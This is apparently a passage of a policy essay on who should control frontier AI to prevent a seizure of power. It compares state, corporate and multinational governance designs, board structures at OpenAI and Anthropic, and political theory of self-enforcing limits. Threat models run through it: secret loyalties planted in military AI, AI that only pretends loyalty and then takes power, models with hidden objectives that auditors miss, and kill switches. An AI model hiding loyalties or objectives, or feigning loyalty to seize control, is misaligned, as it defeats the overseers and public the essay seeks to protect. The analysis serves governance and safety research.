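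Several state laboratories would be a better check on a president if they did not all answer to him. In an interview with Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar wanted more than one branch of government to have the best AI systems. A laboratory under Congress would probably do more to restrain a president than a fourth laboratory under the Defense Department.

Private ownership already offers some of that independence, because a president cannot simply dismiss a company's chief executive. But Davidson thinks even several companies might be in a weak position to refuse a president who wanted AI without guardrails. Forethought notes that government contracts often forbid companies to retain any data, so they may not even know how the government uses what they sell. Nationalizing the companies separately would remove a great deal of protection against an executive coup if they can refuse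 a president and survive, but little if they nearly always give in.

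## The case for dividing control between states, companies and allies

If a company can refuse a president's demands and survive, it shares control of its AI with the president. Some researchers want to arrange this kind of shared control deliberately. They think the danger of a seizure depends less on who owns frontier AI than on whether any one person or body can direct it alone. On this view, private and state monopolies are dangerous for much the same reason, and either would be safer if several independent people had to agree before anyone used the AI for something drastic.

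Few people would object to dividing control in the abstract. The difficulty is deciding who appoints the people in charge, who can veto their decisions, who sees what they are doing and who can cut off their access.

### Bostrom's open global investment model

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes leaving AGI to companies that operate under rules set by a host government, probably the United States, and whose shares almost anyone in the world can buy. He thinks the present arrangement is roughly like this.

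Shareholders would choose the board, and Bostrom suggests three classes of shares, with one, ten or a thousand votes per share. The classes with more votes might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI, and founders and other key parties might get the thousand-vote shares. Foreign governments could also invest, perhaps with a limit of 20 percent for any one country.

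Bostrom offers these numbers only as illustrations, but they greatly affect who would control the company. If 1 percent of the shares carried a thousand votes each and the rest carried one, the holders of that 1 percent would have about 91 percent of the votes, so a few founders could run a company that millions of people owned. Bostrom does say that votes as well as profits should ideally be spread widely. He also estimates that worldwide ownership would be less unequal than under an American national project, with a Gini coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 against 0.96, where 1 means that one person owns everything. That is a reasonable point about fairness, but it has little bearing on the risk of a coup, because someone can direct a company without owning much of it.

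The company would decide what to build and who to sell it to. The host government could block a product, or stop work on more advanced models until the company met safety standards. Bostrom calls this a kind of "dual veto". In return, the government would promise not to nationalize the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. Bostrom expects rich and well-connected shareholders to press the government to keep those promises, because their own money would be at stake.

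To monitor the company, Bostrom wants a board that meets more often than usual and has its own means of internal oversight. Officials might meet regularly with the company, perhaps with congressional leaders present, or place their own people inside it. A stock-market listing would add disclosure duties and whistleblower provisions, which he counts among the reasons AI companies had stayed private.

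Other countries could also get the power to cut off access. The company could put some data centres abroad, where governments could seize them if the United States broke its promises. Bostrom also suggests giving each of M countries a cryptographic key for sending regular signed messages to the American data centres. The data centres would run only while at least N countries kept sending messages, so any M − N + 1 countries could shut them down by withholding their messages. With nine countries and a threshold of four, it would take six.

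Bostrom designed the keys to protect investors from expropriation. If a president dismantled elections but left the shareholders alone, foreign governments would have no contractual reason to act.

I am also unsure how independent the two holders of the dual veto would remain. Bostrom expects that if AI advances very fast, regulators will not keep up and much will depend on the judgement of a few people in key positions, so he thinks the company and the government may need to work unusually closely together. But a board and a task force that meet constantly and share staff may stop checking each other. This would matter most in the single-company version of his model, where the government helps to suppress the company's rivals. Bostrom takes no position on whether one company or several would be better.

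### A project run by several democracies

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) starts from the possibility that whoever first builds AGI will soon have superintelligence, and with it enough power to dominate the world. The board governing the AGI project would then be something like a world government. Forethought would want several democracies on that board, so that if one government became authoritarian, the others could oppose it.

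A companion note, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), includes a draft treaty with nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to making advanced chips. Together they would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and no member could train a model using more than 10^27 operations without the project's approval.

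Countries would vote in proportion to their equity. The United States would have 52 percent, and the other eight founders would have 15 percent between them. The treaty would reserve 10 percent for countries that refrain from training their own frontier models, with half divided equally among them and half by population. Later investors could buy the remaining 23 percent. Forethought argues that a country's voting weight should not rise with later population growth, because after AGI a country might be able to multiply its citizens, including digital ones.

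Forethought proposes that ordinary decisions should need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, so the United States would have to persuade five of its eight allies. These decisions include which company builds the AI, when to deploy a model and what limits to put on its "model spec", the document that describes how it should behave. One suggested limit is that the AI must not be loyal to any single country or person.

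The draft treaty leaves out the second condition. Under that text, the United States would need only about 15 more percentage points, which it could get from later investors without the support of any founding ally. Companies could also buy equity but would get no votes. If they bought 22 of the 23 points on offer and the votes attached to those points lapsed, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 78, exactly two-thirds, and could make every major decision alone. A president's lawyers would find this gap, even though it is probably a drafting slip and the note says many of its specifics are likely to be wrong.

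The physical safeguards are stronger. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all founding members would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) and give each founder a part, so that unlocking them would take two-thirds of the founders. Forethought intends these measures in case the United States tries to take full control once AGI exists. The plan is much less detailed on transparency. Members would accept oversight of their own large training runs, but the plan includes no right for allies to inspect how American agencies use the finished AI.

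One reason to expect nine governments to resist autocracy better than one is that few leaders of democracies want to be dictators. The median leader in a group is therefore much less likely to want this than a leader picked at random. If each of nine leaders independently had a 10 percent chance of wanting to be a dictator, the chance that at least five did would be below 0.1 percent. But this only helps if the median leader decides, and the American president makes ordinary decisions alone. The leaders' ambitions may also not be independent, since the same crisis could tempt them all at once.

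A coalition would also weaken some outside checks. Forethought thinks a private company is less likely than a government project to become a world government, because the company's government can watch it and take it over. Other countries might restrain a single government by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment, but fewer outsiders could do so if the countries that make the equipment were part of the project. Forethought still tentatively favours the international project, but lists concentration of power among its disadvantages compared with well-regulated private companies.

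The arrangement would last until five years after AGI or until 2045, whichever came first, because people should be able to design something better with AGI's help. The allies would then have to renegotiate at a time when the United States might need them least.

### A national project with safeguards

Davidson and colleagues would rather avoid a central project, because they fear secret loyalties and exclusive access, but they list safeguards that one should have. The legislature might have to approve the appointment and dismissal of the project's top officials. Approval of dismissals is probably more important, because confirming an honest director achieves little if the president can then dismiss her. Especially dangerous decisions could require agreement from several senior officials or the legislature. Legislative committees, courts and ideally allied governments would oversee the project,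 and a formal rule would forbid anyone to use its AI for a politician's or party's gain.

The companies licensed to adapt and resell the project's models would know a lot about what the technology could do, but they could not stop the project from misusing it.

Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes that Congress create a civilian board of technical experts with binding authority over the training of large models and their use inside the project. Her model for appointments is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons facilities but can only make recommendations. The president names up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no party can hold more than three seats.

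Technical staff would have to argue that a model is safe before training it, after the first stage of training, before using it internally and before giving it access to more systems. A supermajority of the board would have to approve each step. On a five-member board, a two-thirds rule would require four votes, so three members from the president's party could not approve a model alone.

Hastings-Woodhouse also wants many people to be able to see what the project is doing. Staff would report dangerous capabilities to the board, to officials in the executive branch and to separate audit and risk teams. The auditors might work under a special inspector general, like the one the government appointed for the reconstruction of Afghanistan. An employee who disagreed with a decision could appeal to a panel outside their chain of command, and could remain anonymous by having someone else argue the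 case. Ideally, even a junior technician could briefly halt a training run. The president could also order a halt, but only through a designated member of staff, because the data centres would have no outside connection.

All this makes it easy to stop the project and hard to push it forward, which is sensible if the worry is an accident. It does less to stop a president from misusing a model that already works. Hastings-Woodhouse deliberately limits the board to technical safety, partly to keep it from becoming too powerful, and leaves strategic uses of AI to the wider policy establishment. She treats concentration of power as beyond her scope. The board could therefore certify a model as safe and have no say if the president then used it against his opponents. Congress could have the board enforce the rule against partisan use, but then five people would be judging how an elected government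 uses its most powerful tool.

She asks the project to plan for a coup by its own insiders, with emergency shutdowns or military intervention as possible responses. Those responses could work against a rogue director, but if the plotter is the commander-in-chief, someone else would have to be able to order the shutdown.

### Private developers under a regulator

The remaining design leaves several companies in competition and gives the state power to block their models. Company boards still appoint executives, and a company can still refuse to sell to the government. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals of this kind that were before Congress in December 2026. Each would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary answers to the president.

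| Proposal | Who tests models | What the government could do | Who could misuse the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | Block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards | Officials who block a disfavoured company on vague grounds, or auditors too close to a company |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Refuse the approval that every advanced model needs before release | Officials who withhold approval until a company does them a favour |
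| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, block release and limit how fast capabilities grow | A president who learns every company's secrets and holds back the ones he dislikes |

The FRONTIER Act gives officials the least power to abuse, but independent testers can be no more independent than the body that licenses them. Under an apparent forerunner of the bill, discussed in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would license the testers. The commerce secretary set up CAISI within his own department, so a secretary could use its licensing power to favour compliant testers.

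According to Policy Gradients, the original FRONTIER Act would also have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three current proposals overrides stronger state laws. This matters because it leaves some power over the companies with governors and legislatures that the president does not appoint.

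Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. The Act's particular danger is that slow approval could create exclusive access to a finished model, even if nobody planned it. While the model waits for approval, the developer's staff and any agency with early access may be able to use it, but the public and the opposition cannot.

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to restrain company insiders. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, and CAISI could require "meaningful human oversight" of AI development, which in effect would let it ban fully automated AI research. A chief executive who wanted AI systems to plant secret loyalties in their successors would then have to do it with people watching. But the bill would also put federal staff inside every frontier developer, and a president could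 use what they learned. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, while most other measures would wait 18 months, so until then he would probably have that power without the standards that should guide him.

Still, the power to block a model doesn't let a president command it. A president with any of these powers could hurt a company that refused to build AI loyal to him, but he would need the company to give in before he got that AI.

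### Whether the safeguards would last

The main objection to safeguards inside a central project is that they are policies of the institution they restrain, so someone strong enough to seize power may be strong enough to repeal them first. Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many of them in this way.

Supporters of divided control reply that no single party can remove all the safeguards. A government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself. If it tries to end transparency or shared decision-making, other powerful people lose something and can resist together. There is also less excuse for removing safeguards that barely slow the work.

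Davidson and colleagues also think many usurpers would be opportunists. A leader might never consider a coup until he asks an AI without guardrails how to achieve his aims, and it tells him that seizing power is the best way and gives him a plan with plausible deniability. Without access to such a system, he may never try. They think removing such opportunities might prevent most attempts, even if a determined leader could still succeed.

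The argument about contracts seems weakest when the state owns the only project, because the government is then both supplier and customer, and nobody else can insist on the terms. This supports the preference for a public-private partnership over nationalization. Keys and data centres in foreign hands are a stronger check, because a president cannot remove them by changing domestic law.

The argument about opportunists is plausible, though it is a guess about psychology, unsupported by figures. If it is right, safeguards can be useful without being unbreakable, but they have to be in place early. Davidson and colleagues point out that even powerful people have reason to support safeguards while nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power. That reason will weaken as it becomes clear who is ahead.

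### When a president orders the AI to serve him

Suppose the nine-country project has built AGI, and an American president orders it to put his instructions above the law. Of the four designs, the nine-country project has the strongest physical defences against him.

He would start with the lawful route. Changing whom the AI obeys is a major decision, so under the stricter rule he would need five allied governments to agree. They would have good reason to refuse, since he could next use an AI that obeyed him against them.

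His 52 percent still lets him pass, on the American vote alone, any decision that the treaty does not list as major. That probably includes budgets and the choice of day-to-day managers. He can fill those posts with friends. Fewer people will then object to what he does next, though this does not make the AI loyal to him.

He then turns to the contractor, which is probably an American company under American law, and tells its engineers to train a loyal copy in secret. Splitting the encrypted weights protects a stored model, but the model has to be usable somewhere during training and while it runs, and half the computing power is in the United States. I would expect the design to fail here unless allied inspectors are in the building or an engineer reveals the order.

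If an engineer does talk, the president can send troops to the data centres. If the allied leaders then use their kill switches and the switches work, he has the chips but no usable model. He can try to train a new one, but his former partners hold the other half of the computing power and much of the chip supply chain. He has also shown Congress, the courts and his own officers what he is doing. The shutdown would badly hurt the allies' own economies, which would have come to depend on these systems, and he could threaten them with worse. I think they would probably do it anyway, because they would be in danger themselves.

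I am much less confident about what the allies would do if he asked for less. Suppose he doesn't try to change the AI's loyalties, but has federal agencies use the approved model to search his opponents' tax returns, business records and old messages for anything they can prosecute, without anyone moving weights or touching a data centre. To stop him, the allies would have to switch off their own AI over what he would call ordinary American law enforcement, and I expect they would protest and leave it running. A rule against partisan use could give them grounds to act sooner, but only if the project made it a condition of deployment and let them see the agencies' logs.

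## How company insiders could seize power, and what stands in their way

Kill switches in allied capitals mainly guard against a seizure of power by a president. Whether taking AI away from private companies would lower the risk of a seizure also depends on how dangerous those companies would be if they kept it. Since a chief executive commands no soldiers or police, he would have to use the state's power or build a substitute for it.

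### Four routes to power

The most direct route is for insiders to plant a secret loyalty to themselves in AI that the state's armed forces later buy. For this to work, AI must do nearly all of the company's research, so that no employee notices the loyalty, and whoever tests the finished system must miss it too. The armed forces must also rely on AI so heavily that it can use force itself or stop others from doing so.

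The executive would also need better control over AI than anyone has yet demonstrated. As Davidson and colleagues point out, AI that only pretended to be loyal could help a plotter seize power and then take it for itself. An executive who understood this risk might hesitate, unless he had too much faith in his engineers.

Outsiders would not see the loyalty itself, so the first visible sign would probably be an arrangement that makes one easy to hide, such as an army buying autonomous weapons from a supplier that refuses to let outsiders examine its training data and code. An executive with far better hacking AI than anyone else could instead take over robots that the army had bought from other companies. Keeping a strong hacking model inside the company would be an early but ambiguous sign of this, because a responsible company might do the same, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

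A company could instead try to build its own armed force. It would first use AI to design factories and robots, then use the robots to build more of both, and later use some of that capacity to make weapons. Davidson and colleagues note that AI could do the weapons research without human workers who might blow the whistle. They expect AI to do a month's or even a year's worth of thinking in a day. Factories, test ranges and power stations would not speed up nearly as much, so this route needs AI that is very good at physical work as well as research. It would also be the hardest route to hide. The first sign would be a developer acquiring more land, electricity and robot factories than its civilian sales could explain.

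Economic growth is a slower route to power. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a country with superintelligence might come to dominate others by outgrowing them for long enough. In principle, a company could outgrow its own government in the same way. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45 percent in three months. If that growth rate held, the company's annual revenue would pass the US government's, which is roughly $5 trillion, in about three years.

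The company's revenue almost certainly won't keep growing like that. AI would have to do most kinds of work, including physical work, and the company would need a lead large enough that rivals could not undercut its prices. Revenue also exaggerates a company's power. At the quarter's adjusted operating margin of 11 percent, a company with $5 trillion in sales would make about $550 billion in operating profit, which is less than the United States spends on defence. The first sign of such growth would be one developer's sales pulling away from its rivals' while public budgets came to depend on its taxes. That would give its chief executive a great deal of bargaining power, but he would still need courts and police to protect the company's property.

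Political influence requires the least from AI, since exclusive access to the best AI for political work might be enough. The early signs would be heavy election spending, officials who relied on the company's AI for advice, and rules that kept changing in the company's favour. All of these can be legal and look much like ordinary lobbying, so it would be hard to know when to worry. But influence over officials doesn't by itself give a company leader control of the state. The leader would probably need an ally in office who was willing to break the rules, and the result might then be an executive coup backed by the company.

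### What happened at OpenAI in 2023

All four routes assume that nobody inside the company stops the chief executive. The best-known attempt to remove the head of an AI company began on November 17, 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the business, and its members had a duty to the nonprofit's mission rather than to investors. On paper, the board was about as strong an internal check as a company can have.

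After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). Investors also pressed the board. Four days after the dismissal, Altman was back and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving. According to *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an independent review later blamed a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, though people still dispute what happened.

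The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman and used it, but the dismissal failed because the company was worth little without its staff, who preferred him. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, whose paper Gioino describes, argue that the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted, since Altman stayed and prominent safety researchers eventually left. They compare OpenAI with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors refused in 2021 to renew an Israeli licence. Its parent company, Unilever, overrode them the next year.

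A board could still stop a chief executive in some circumstances. OpenAI's staff were choosing between a popular boss and directors who had explained themselves badly. If the board had shown them evidence that he was building secret loyalties into military AI, many of them would presumably have taken its side. But a board would need to have such evidence early.

### Who could stop a chief executive now

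Under OpenAI's October 2025 reorganization, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation owns 26 percent of the business and can appoint and remove all of its directors. The Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Fried thinks the Foundation's directors are as free to act as the 2023 board was. But Gioino reports that Altman selected the current board, and nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board. The exceptions include Zico Kolter, the safety committee's chair, who serves only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026 and attends company board meetings without a vote.

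Altman or someone he designates still makes the first decision on whether a model is safe enough to release. The committee can overrule that decision, but the power to halt releases offers little protection against an executive who wants AI to corrupt its successors, because the executive could use it inside the company for months before releasing anything.

Two special shares divide most of the control over Anthropic, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, holds one and uses it to elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds the other, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. In practice the trust elects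 four directors and the founders control the election of three.

The founders' control does not depend on their wealth. A founder could give away 98 percent of their shares and still have a say in how to cast the founders' vote, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The chief executive, Dario Amodei, does not hold this control alone. If most of the founders cannot agree, their share of the vote follows the public shareholders' votes.

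The trust could stop Amodei most easily. Anthropic says its board selects and oversees the chief executive, so four directors elected by the trust could outvote the other three and dismiss him. The founders' share could not prevent this, because the other three directors would still be a minority. But the trust has to act through its directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing gives trustees no authority over strategy or daily management, so they cannot order anyone to stop training a model.

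The trust's majority also depends on its filling its seats. Trust-appointed directors became a majority in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic announced that Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, was joining the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the trust's four seats was vacant again by early October. That left three trust-elected directors and three others, who were Amodei, his sister Daniela and a director elected by investors. Under the rules in force before the share sale, the chief executive broke ties, so the vacancy raised the legal question of whether he could have used that vote to keep his own job.

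A more serious weakness is that other people can overrule the trust. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, a special class of stock given to employees lets the founders do so if the employees join them. If a board dismissed a popular chief executive and his co-founders and staff rallied behind him, much as happened at OpenAI, Anthropic's rules would give them a lawful way to win.

The founders' share expires after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders in the company that holds it. The trust would then have the most power over the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that directors would also start serving staggered three-year terms, which would slow anyone trying to replace them all.

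The trust's share has no expiry date, but the filing provides for the possibility that it goes away. Under the terms Gioino described in June, before the share sale, a supermajority of investors could end the trust and remove its directors. Fried likes this because it discourages trustees from acting recklessly with investors' money. It is a drawback for anyone worried about a seizure of power, since the trustees might have to make themselves very unpopular with investors to prevent one.

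Much therefore depends on who the trustees are. The founders helped choose the first ones, and Kevin Frazier, a law professor quoted by Stokel-Walker, calls choosing five people for such a role "a gamble of sorts" on their character. The current trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. People with established reputations may be harder to intimidate, but Mowshowitz thinks the trust still looks well suited to general governance but not to AI safety. Trustees who cannot tell what a model has learned would have to rely on staff to warn them.

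Elon Musk has fewer people to persuade. His AI developer, xAI, became part of SpaceX in February 2026. He has long run SpaceX and held most of its shareholder votes, so he could replace a board that tried to dismiss him. No independent trust elects SpaceX's directors, which means that nearly everyone who could stop him is outside the company.

Musk also has assets that other AI executives lack. SpaceX launches military satellites and runs Starlink, a satellite internet service that armies use. By his own account, he refused a Ukrainian request in 2022 to switch on Starlink near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. His decision affected a military operation without requiring any soldiers. But declining to provide a service is very far from seizing a state, and many people would want a company to be free to decline.

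### What outsiders can see

Boards, trustees and governments can only act on what they know, and they may know little about models that a company uses but does not sell. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) call such use internal deployment in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. The most advanced systems will exist inside their developers first, and Stix and colleagues expect companies to keep a growing number of them in-house permanently. A company that uses its best model to automate its own research can pull ahead of its rivals, and it reveals less by not selling that model.

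Stix and colleagues found that governance of AI companies' internal use of their own models appeared to be absent in April 2025. They fear that a company could accumulate power unnoticed and then disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or all at once. They consider it plausible that companies use internal models with little scrutiny and incomplete guardrails, but there was no public evidence either way. They want each company to limit who can use its strongest models, set up a board to oversee internal use, and tell selected officials what a system can do before employees start using it.

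Some of the law needed for this may already exist. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union, and found that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release. California has since passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, and it protects some employees who report such risks.

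This is an improvement, but the summaries are confidential, and the Act defines catastrophic risk in terms of mass casualties and very costly damage. The dangers it lists include a model that evades its developer's control, but that might not cover a model that secretly obeys the developer's chief executive.

Evaluators embedded in a company could see more than the readers of a summary. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to accept them whether or not its rivals do. How much they could find would depend on their access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and three of four teams uncovered it. The fourth team failed. It had no access to the model's weights or training data, and neither does an outside auditor who can only use a model as customers do.

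Moving the models into a government project would not by itself make them easier to see. Stix and colleagues note that many of their concerns would remain the same if companies merged with such a project.

### No army, and perhaps no staff

Unlike the East India Company, no AI developer has an army. Police would arrest a chief executive who tried to take over the country today, and his own employees would probably have reported him first. Many people at these companies worry about the dangers of AI, and any of them could resign or call a journalist. This is good reason to think the risk from company insiders is low at present.

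Some people worry that automation will remove the employees who could witness an attempt to seize power. AI companies are trying to automate research. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as having AI improve AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if that fails. Infobae reported in October 2026 that Claude had written over 90 percent of Anthropic's code contributions the month before. But engineers still direct and review that work, so the figure does not mean that 90 percent of the potential witnesses have gone.

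On the other hand, a plotter would need to replace only the few hundred people, or perhaps the few dozen, who could recognize a loyalty planted in a model. Guards, electricians and lawyers may keep their jobs longer than researchers do, but they cannot tell whom a model is loyal to.

Davidson and colleagues want developers to train their AI researchers to refuse to insert secret loyalties, and to build security that holds even against senior executives. If a company has done this, an executive who wants AI to help him insert them must first remove the refusal, and it would be difficult to find a good time to do so. People may notice if he tries while they still do much of the research. Once AI does it all, he has to get past systems trained to refuse him.

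That protection has to be in place before the staff lose their influence. OpenAI's employees got their chief executive reinstated in four days by threatening to quit, because the company could not run without them. Employees elsewhere could use the same threat to insist on safeguards against a chief executive, but it will stop working once AI can do their jobs.

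## Who can restrain an AI company, and who can restrain the state

Once AI has replaced a company's staff, the state becomes the main check on its chief executive. A court can order him to hand over records, and the police can arrest him. But a president who misuses AI commands many of the people who would have to arrest him. Some opponents of state control conclude that it would leave nobody able to stop whoever holds the AI.

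### The asymmetry argument

An outside enforcer is a body independent of an actor and strong enough to make that actor obey rules. The argument has three steps:

1. An AI company has an outside enforcer, which is the state.
2. The state has no outside enforcer within its own borders.
3. If the state takes over the company's AI, the body that used to police the holder becomes the holder, and nobody replaces it.

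Forethought relies on the first step when it judges a private company less likely than a government project to dominate the world.

Suppose, for illustration, that a company's board and staff fail to stop half of all attempts to seize power, and the government fails to stop one in ten. If these failures are independent, one attempt in twenty succeeds. A state project has only the checks inside the state, so it would be as safe as the company only if those checks failed no more than one time in twenty.

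The failures may not be independent, though. An executive who has won over his regulators has weakened the government's check on him before he tries to seize power. Under private ownership, there is also still a president, who can buy AI from the company. The argument against state control therefore has to show that state ownership would increase the danger from the president more than it would reduce the danger from company insiders.

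### How limits on a ruler can enforce themselves

Presidents and prime ministers regularly hand over power after losing elections, although no stronger body forces them to. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, explains this with a game between a ruler and groups of citizens. He argues that limits on government last only if officials find it in their own interest to respect them.

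The simplest version has a ruler and two groups. The ruler moves first, and either respects both groups' rights or takes something from one or both. Each group then gives in or resists. If both resist, the ruler loses office, but if only one does, resistance fails. Resisting harms a group to some extent even when it succeeds.

The payoffs below are illustrative numbers for a game of this kind. Each group starts with 8, and the ruler gets 2 from holding office. He tries to take 3 from group A. A group loses 1 if it resists.

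| | B stays out | B resists |
|---|---|---|
| A gives in | Ruler 5, A 5, B 8 | Ruler 5, A 5, B 7 |
| A resists | Ruler 5, A 4, B 8 | Ruler 0, A 7, B 7 |

B does better by staying out, whatever A does. A can see this, so it gives in and keeps 5, because resisting alone would leave it with 4. The ruler gets 5 instead of the 2 he would get by respecting A's rights. He would leave A alone only if he expected both groups to resist, which would leave him with nothing.

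B has a reason to help A if the game goes on for years. Suppose that if B stays out now, A will never help B, and the ruler will take 3 from B every year from then on. B should then accept the loss from resisting, provided it values each year more than a quarter as much as the year before. But the ruler can persuade B to stay out by giving it 1 of the 3 he takes from A. B then has 9 a year and the ruler has 4, twice what he would get by respecting everyone's rights. Weingast thinks citizens whose interests differ will find it hard to solve this problem without some coordination.

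Even if the ruler takes 3 from each group, each may be afraid to resist alone. A group gets 5 if it gives in, 7 if both resist, and 4 if it resists alone. So it should resist only if it thinks the other group is more than one-third likely to resist too. An agreed bright line can supply that confidence, because each group knows in advance which acts the other has promised not to tolerate. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) applies similar reasoning to law in general. Without a central enforcer, people have to coordinate punishment themselves, so they need a shared standard of what deserves it.

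Weingast applies the model to England's Glorious Revolution. James II had alienated both main political groupings, the Whigs and the Tories, and in 1688 leading figures from both invited William of Orange to intervene. The Declaration of Rights then listed things a monarch could not do. One was raising taxes without Parliament's consent, and anyone could tell when a king had broken that rule.

A bright line is harder to draw for AI. A rule against giving a president secretly loyal machines is clear enough, but only a few experts could tell whether anyone had broken it. A better rule would forbid something visible, such as deploying a military AI system without an independent audit. The rule also has to be agreed in time. *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* (Weingast 2005) discusses how constitutions often come out of crises, but the first crisis over AI might leave one side too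 strong to bargain with.

James Madison worked on the same problem in the 1780s. In Federalist No. 48 he doubted that written limits would be enough by themselves, and in No. 51 he wanted to give the officials of each branch the means and the personal motives to resist the others. Legislatures and courts make joint resistance easier in Weingast's game because they already exist, meet in public, and can resist a president with little effort or risk by voting or ruling against him. This works less reliably when the president's party controls the legislature, because that party's legislators may gain more from his success than from defending their institution, much as group B gains from the ruler's payment.

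Madison also estimated in No. 46 that a federal army of at most 30,000 men would face state militias of nearly half a million. *Constitution or Conflict?* (Grossman 2002) similarly finds that a constitution is more likely to enforce itself if no party has a big advantage in civil conflict. *Legal Protection of Property Rights* (Huang 2024) concludes that a strong government and the rule of law coexist only when ordinary people can defend themselves. A modern army already has a large advantage over civilians, who are now protected mostly by the possibility that soldiers would refuse to attack them. An army of obedient machines would remove that protection.

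### Why a ruler needs allies

A ruler also has to worry about the people who help him govern. Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* starts from the fact that no independent authority can enforce a deal between a dictator and his allies. If the dictator takes more power than they agreed to, his allies' only effective response is to threaten to replace him. Of the 303 dictators who lost office between 1946 and 2008 by unconstitutional means that Svolik could clearly identify, regime insiders removed 205 and popular uprisings removed 32.

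Svolik calls a regime a contested autocracy while the ruler's allies can still threaten to rebel, and an established autocracy once they can't. Stalin began as first among equals and ended with nothing to fear from his colleagues. Allies hesitate to rebel when they aren't sure of winning, which gives a ruler chances to take a little more power, and each success makes the next rebellion harder. Svolik thinks few dictators become established autocrats.

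This theory is about dictatorships, but it also applies to an elected president who has begun to ignore the courts, because he needs officials and officers who are willing to ignore them too.

*The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (Boix and Svolik, 2009) turns the theory into a model in which a ruler holds some share of the power in a country and needs a certain total to govern. Suppose governing takes 60 percent and he holds 30. He needs allies with another 30, and everyone else together holds 70, which is enough to govern without him. If his share rises above 40 percent, the others hold less than 60 and can no longer replace him, but he still needs some of them until his own share reaches 60.

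Whether allies rebel also depends on what they expect to gain. In the model, each ally gets a benefit *b* from a ruler who keeps his promises and suffers a punishment *r* after joining a failed rebellion. The rebellion succeeds if more than a share *s* of the allies join. If each ally estimates what a challenger would give them with a small error, allies rebel when the challenger's offer is worth more than *s* × (*b* + *r*). For example, if *s* is 0.5, *b* is 2 and *r* is 4, the offer has to be worth more than 3. Doubling the punishment raises that to 5.

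Boix and Svolik therefore doubt that shared beliefs about a bright line decide whether rebellions happen. They think the balance of power and the rewards matter more when the stakes are so high. Councils and legislatures still help, because regular meetings under known rules let allies see whether a ruler is cheating them, but he will abandon these bodies once power shifts far enough towards him. Their data on dictatorships support this, since two indirect measures of such shifts, the concentration of a country's exports and the end of the Cold War, had the effects they predicted on whether legislatures existed.

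This is a serious objection to relying on a bright line alone, but a weaker objection to drawing one early, while the people who agree on it still have the power to defend it.

### What capable AI does to these restraints

AI first reduces the ruler's need for support. Suppose AI accounts for a quarter of all the power in the country, and the rest stays divided as before. If the state owns the AI and the president directs it, he holds that 25 percent plus 30 percent of the remaining 75, or 47.5 percent. Nobody can then govern without him. If independent companies own the AI, he holds only 22.5 percent and needs allies with another 37.5. Nobody can measure power this precisely, but the example shows why ownership could matter even if the technology is the same.

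This assumes that the companies can refuse him. If they can't, their share of the power is effectively his.

A ruler who needs fewer people also has less reason to govern well. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues define the winning coalition as the smallest set of people whose support keeps a leader in power. They argue that leaders with a small coalition reward those few supporters at the expense of public services. AI that replaced officials and soldiers could shrink the coalition to a few technicians and commanders.

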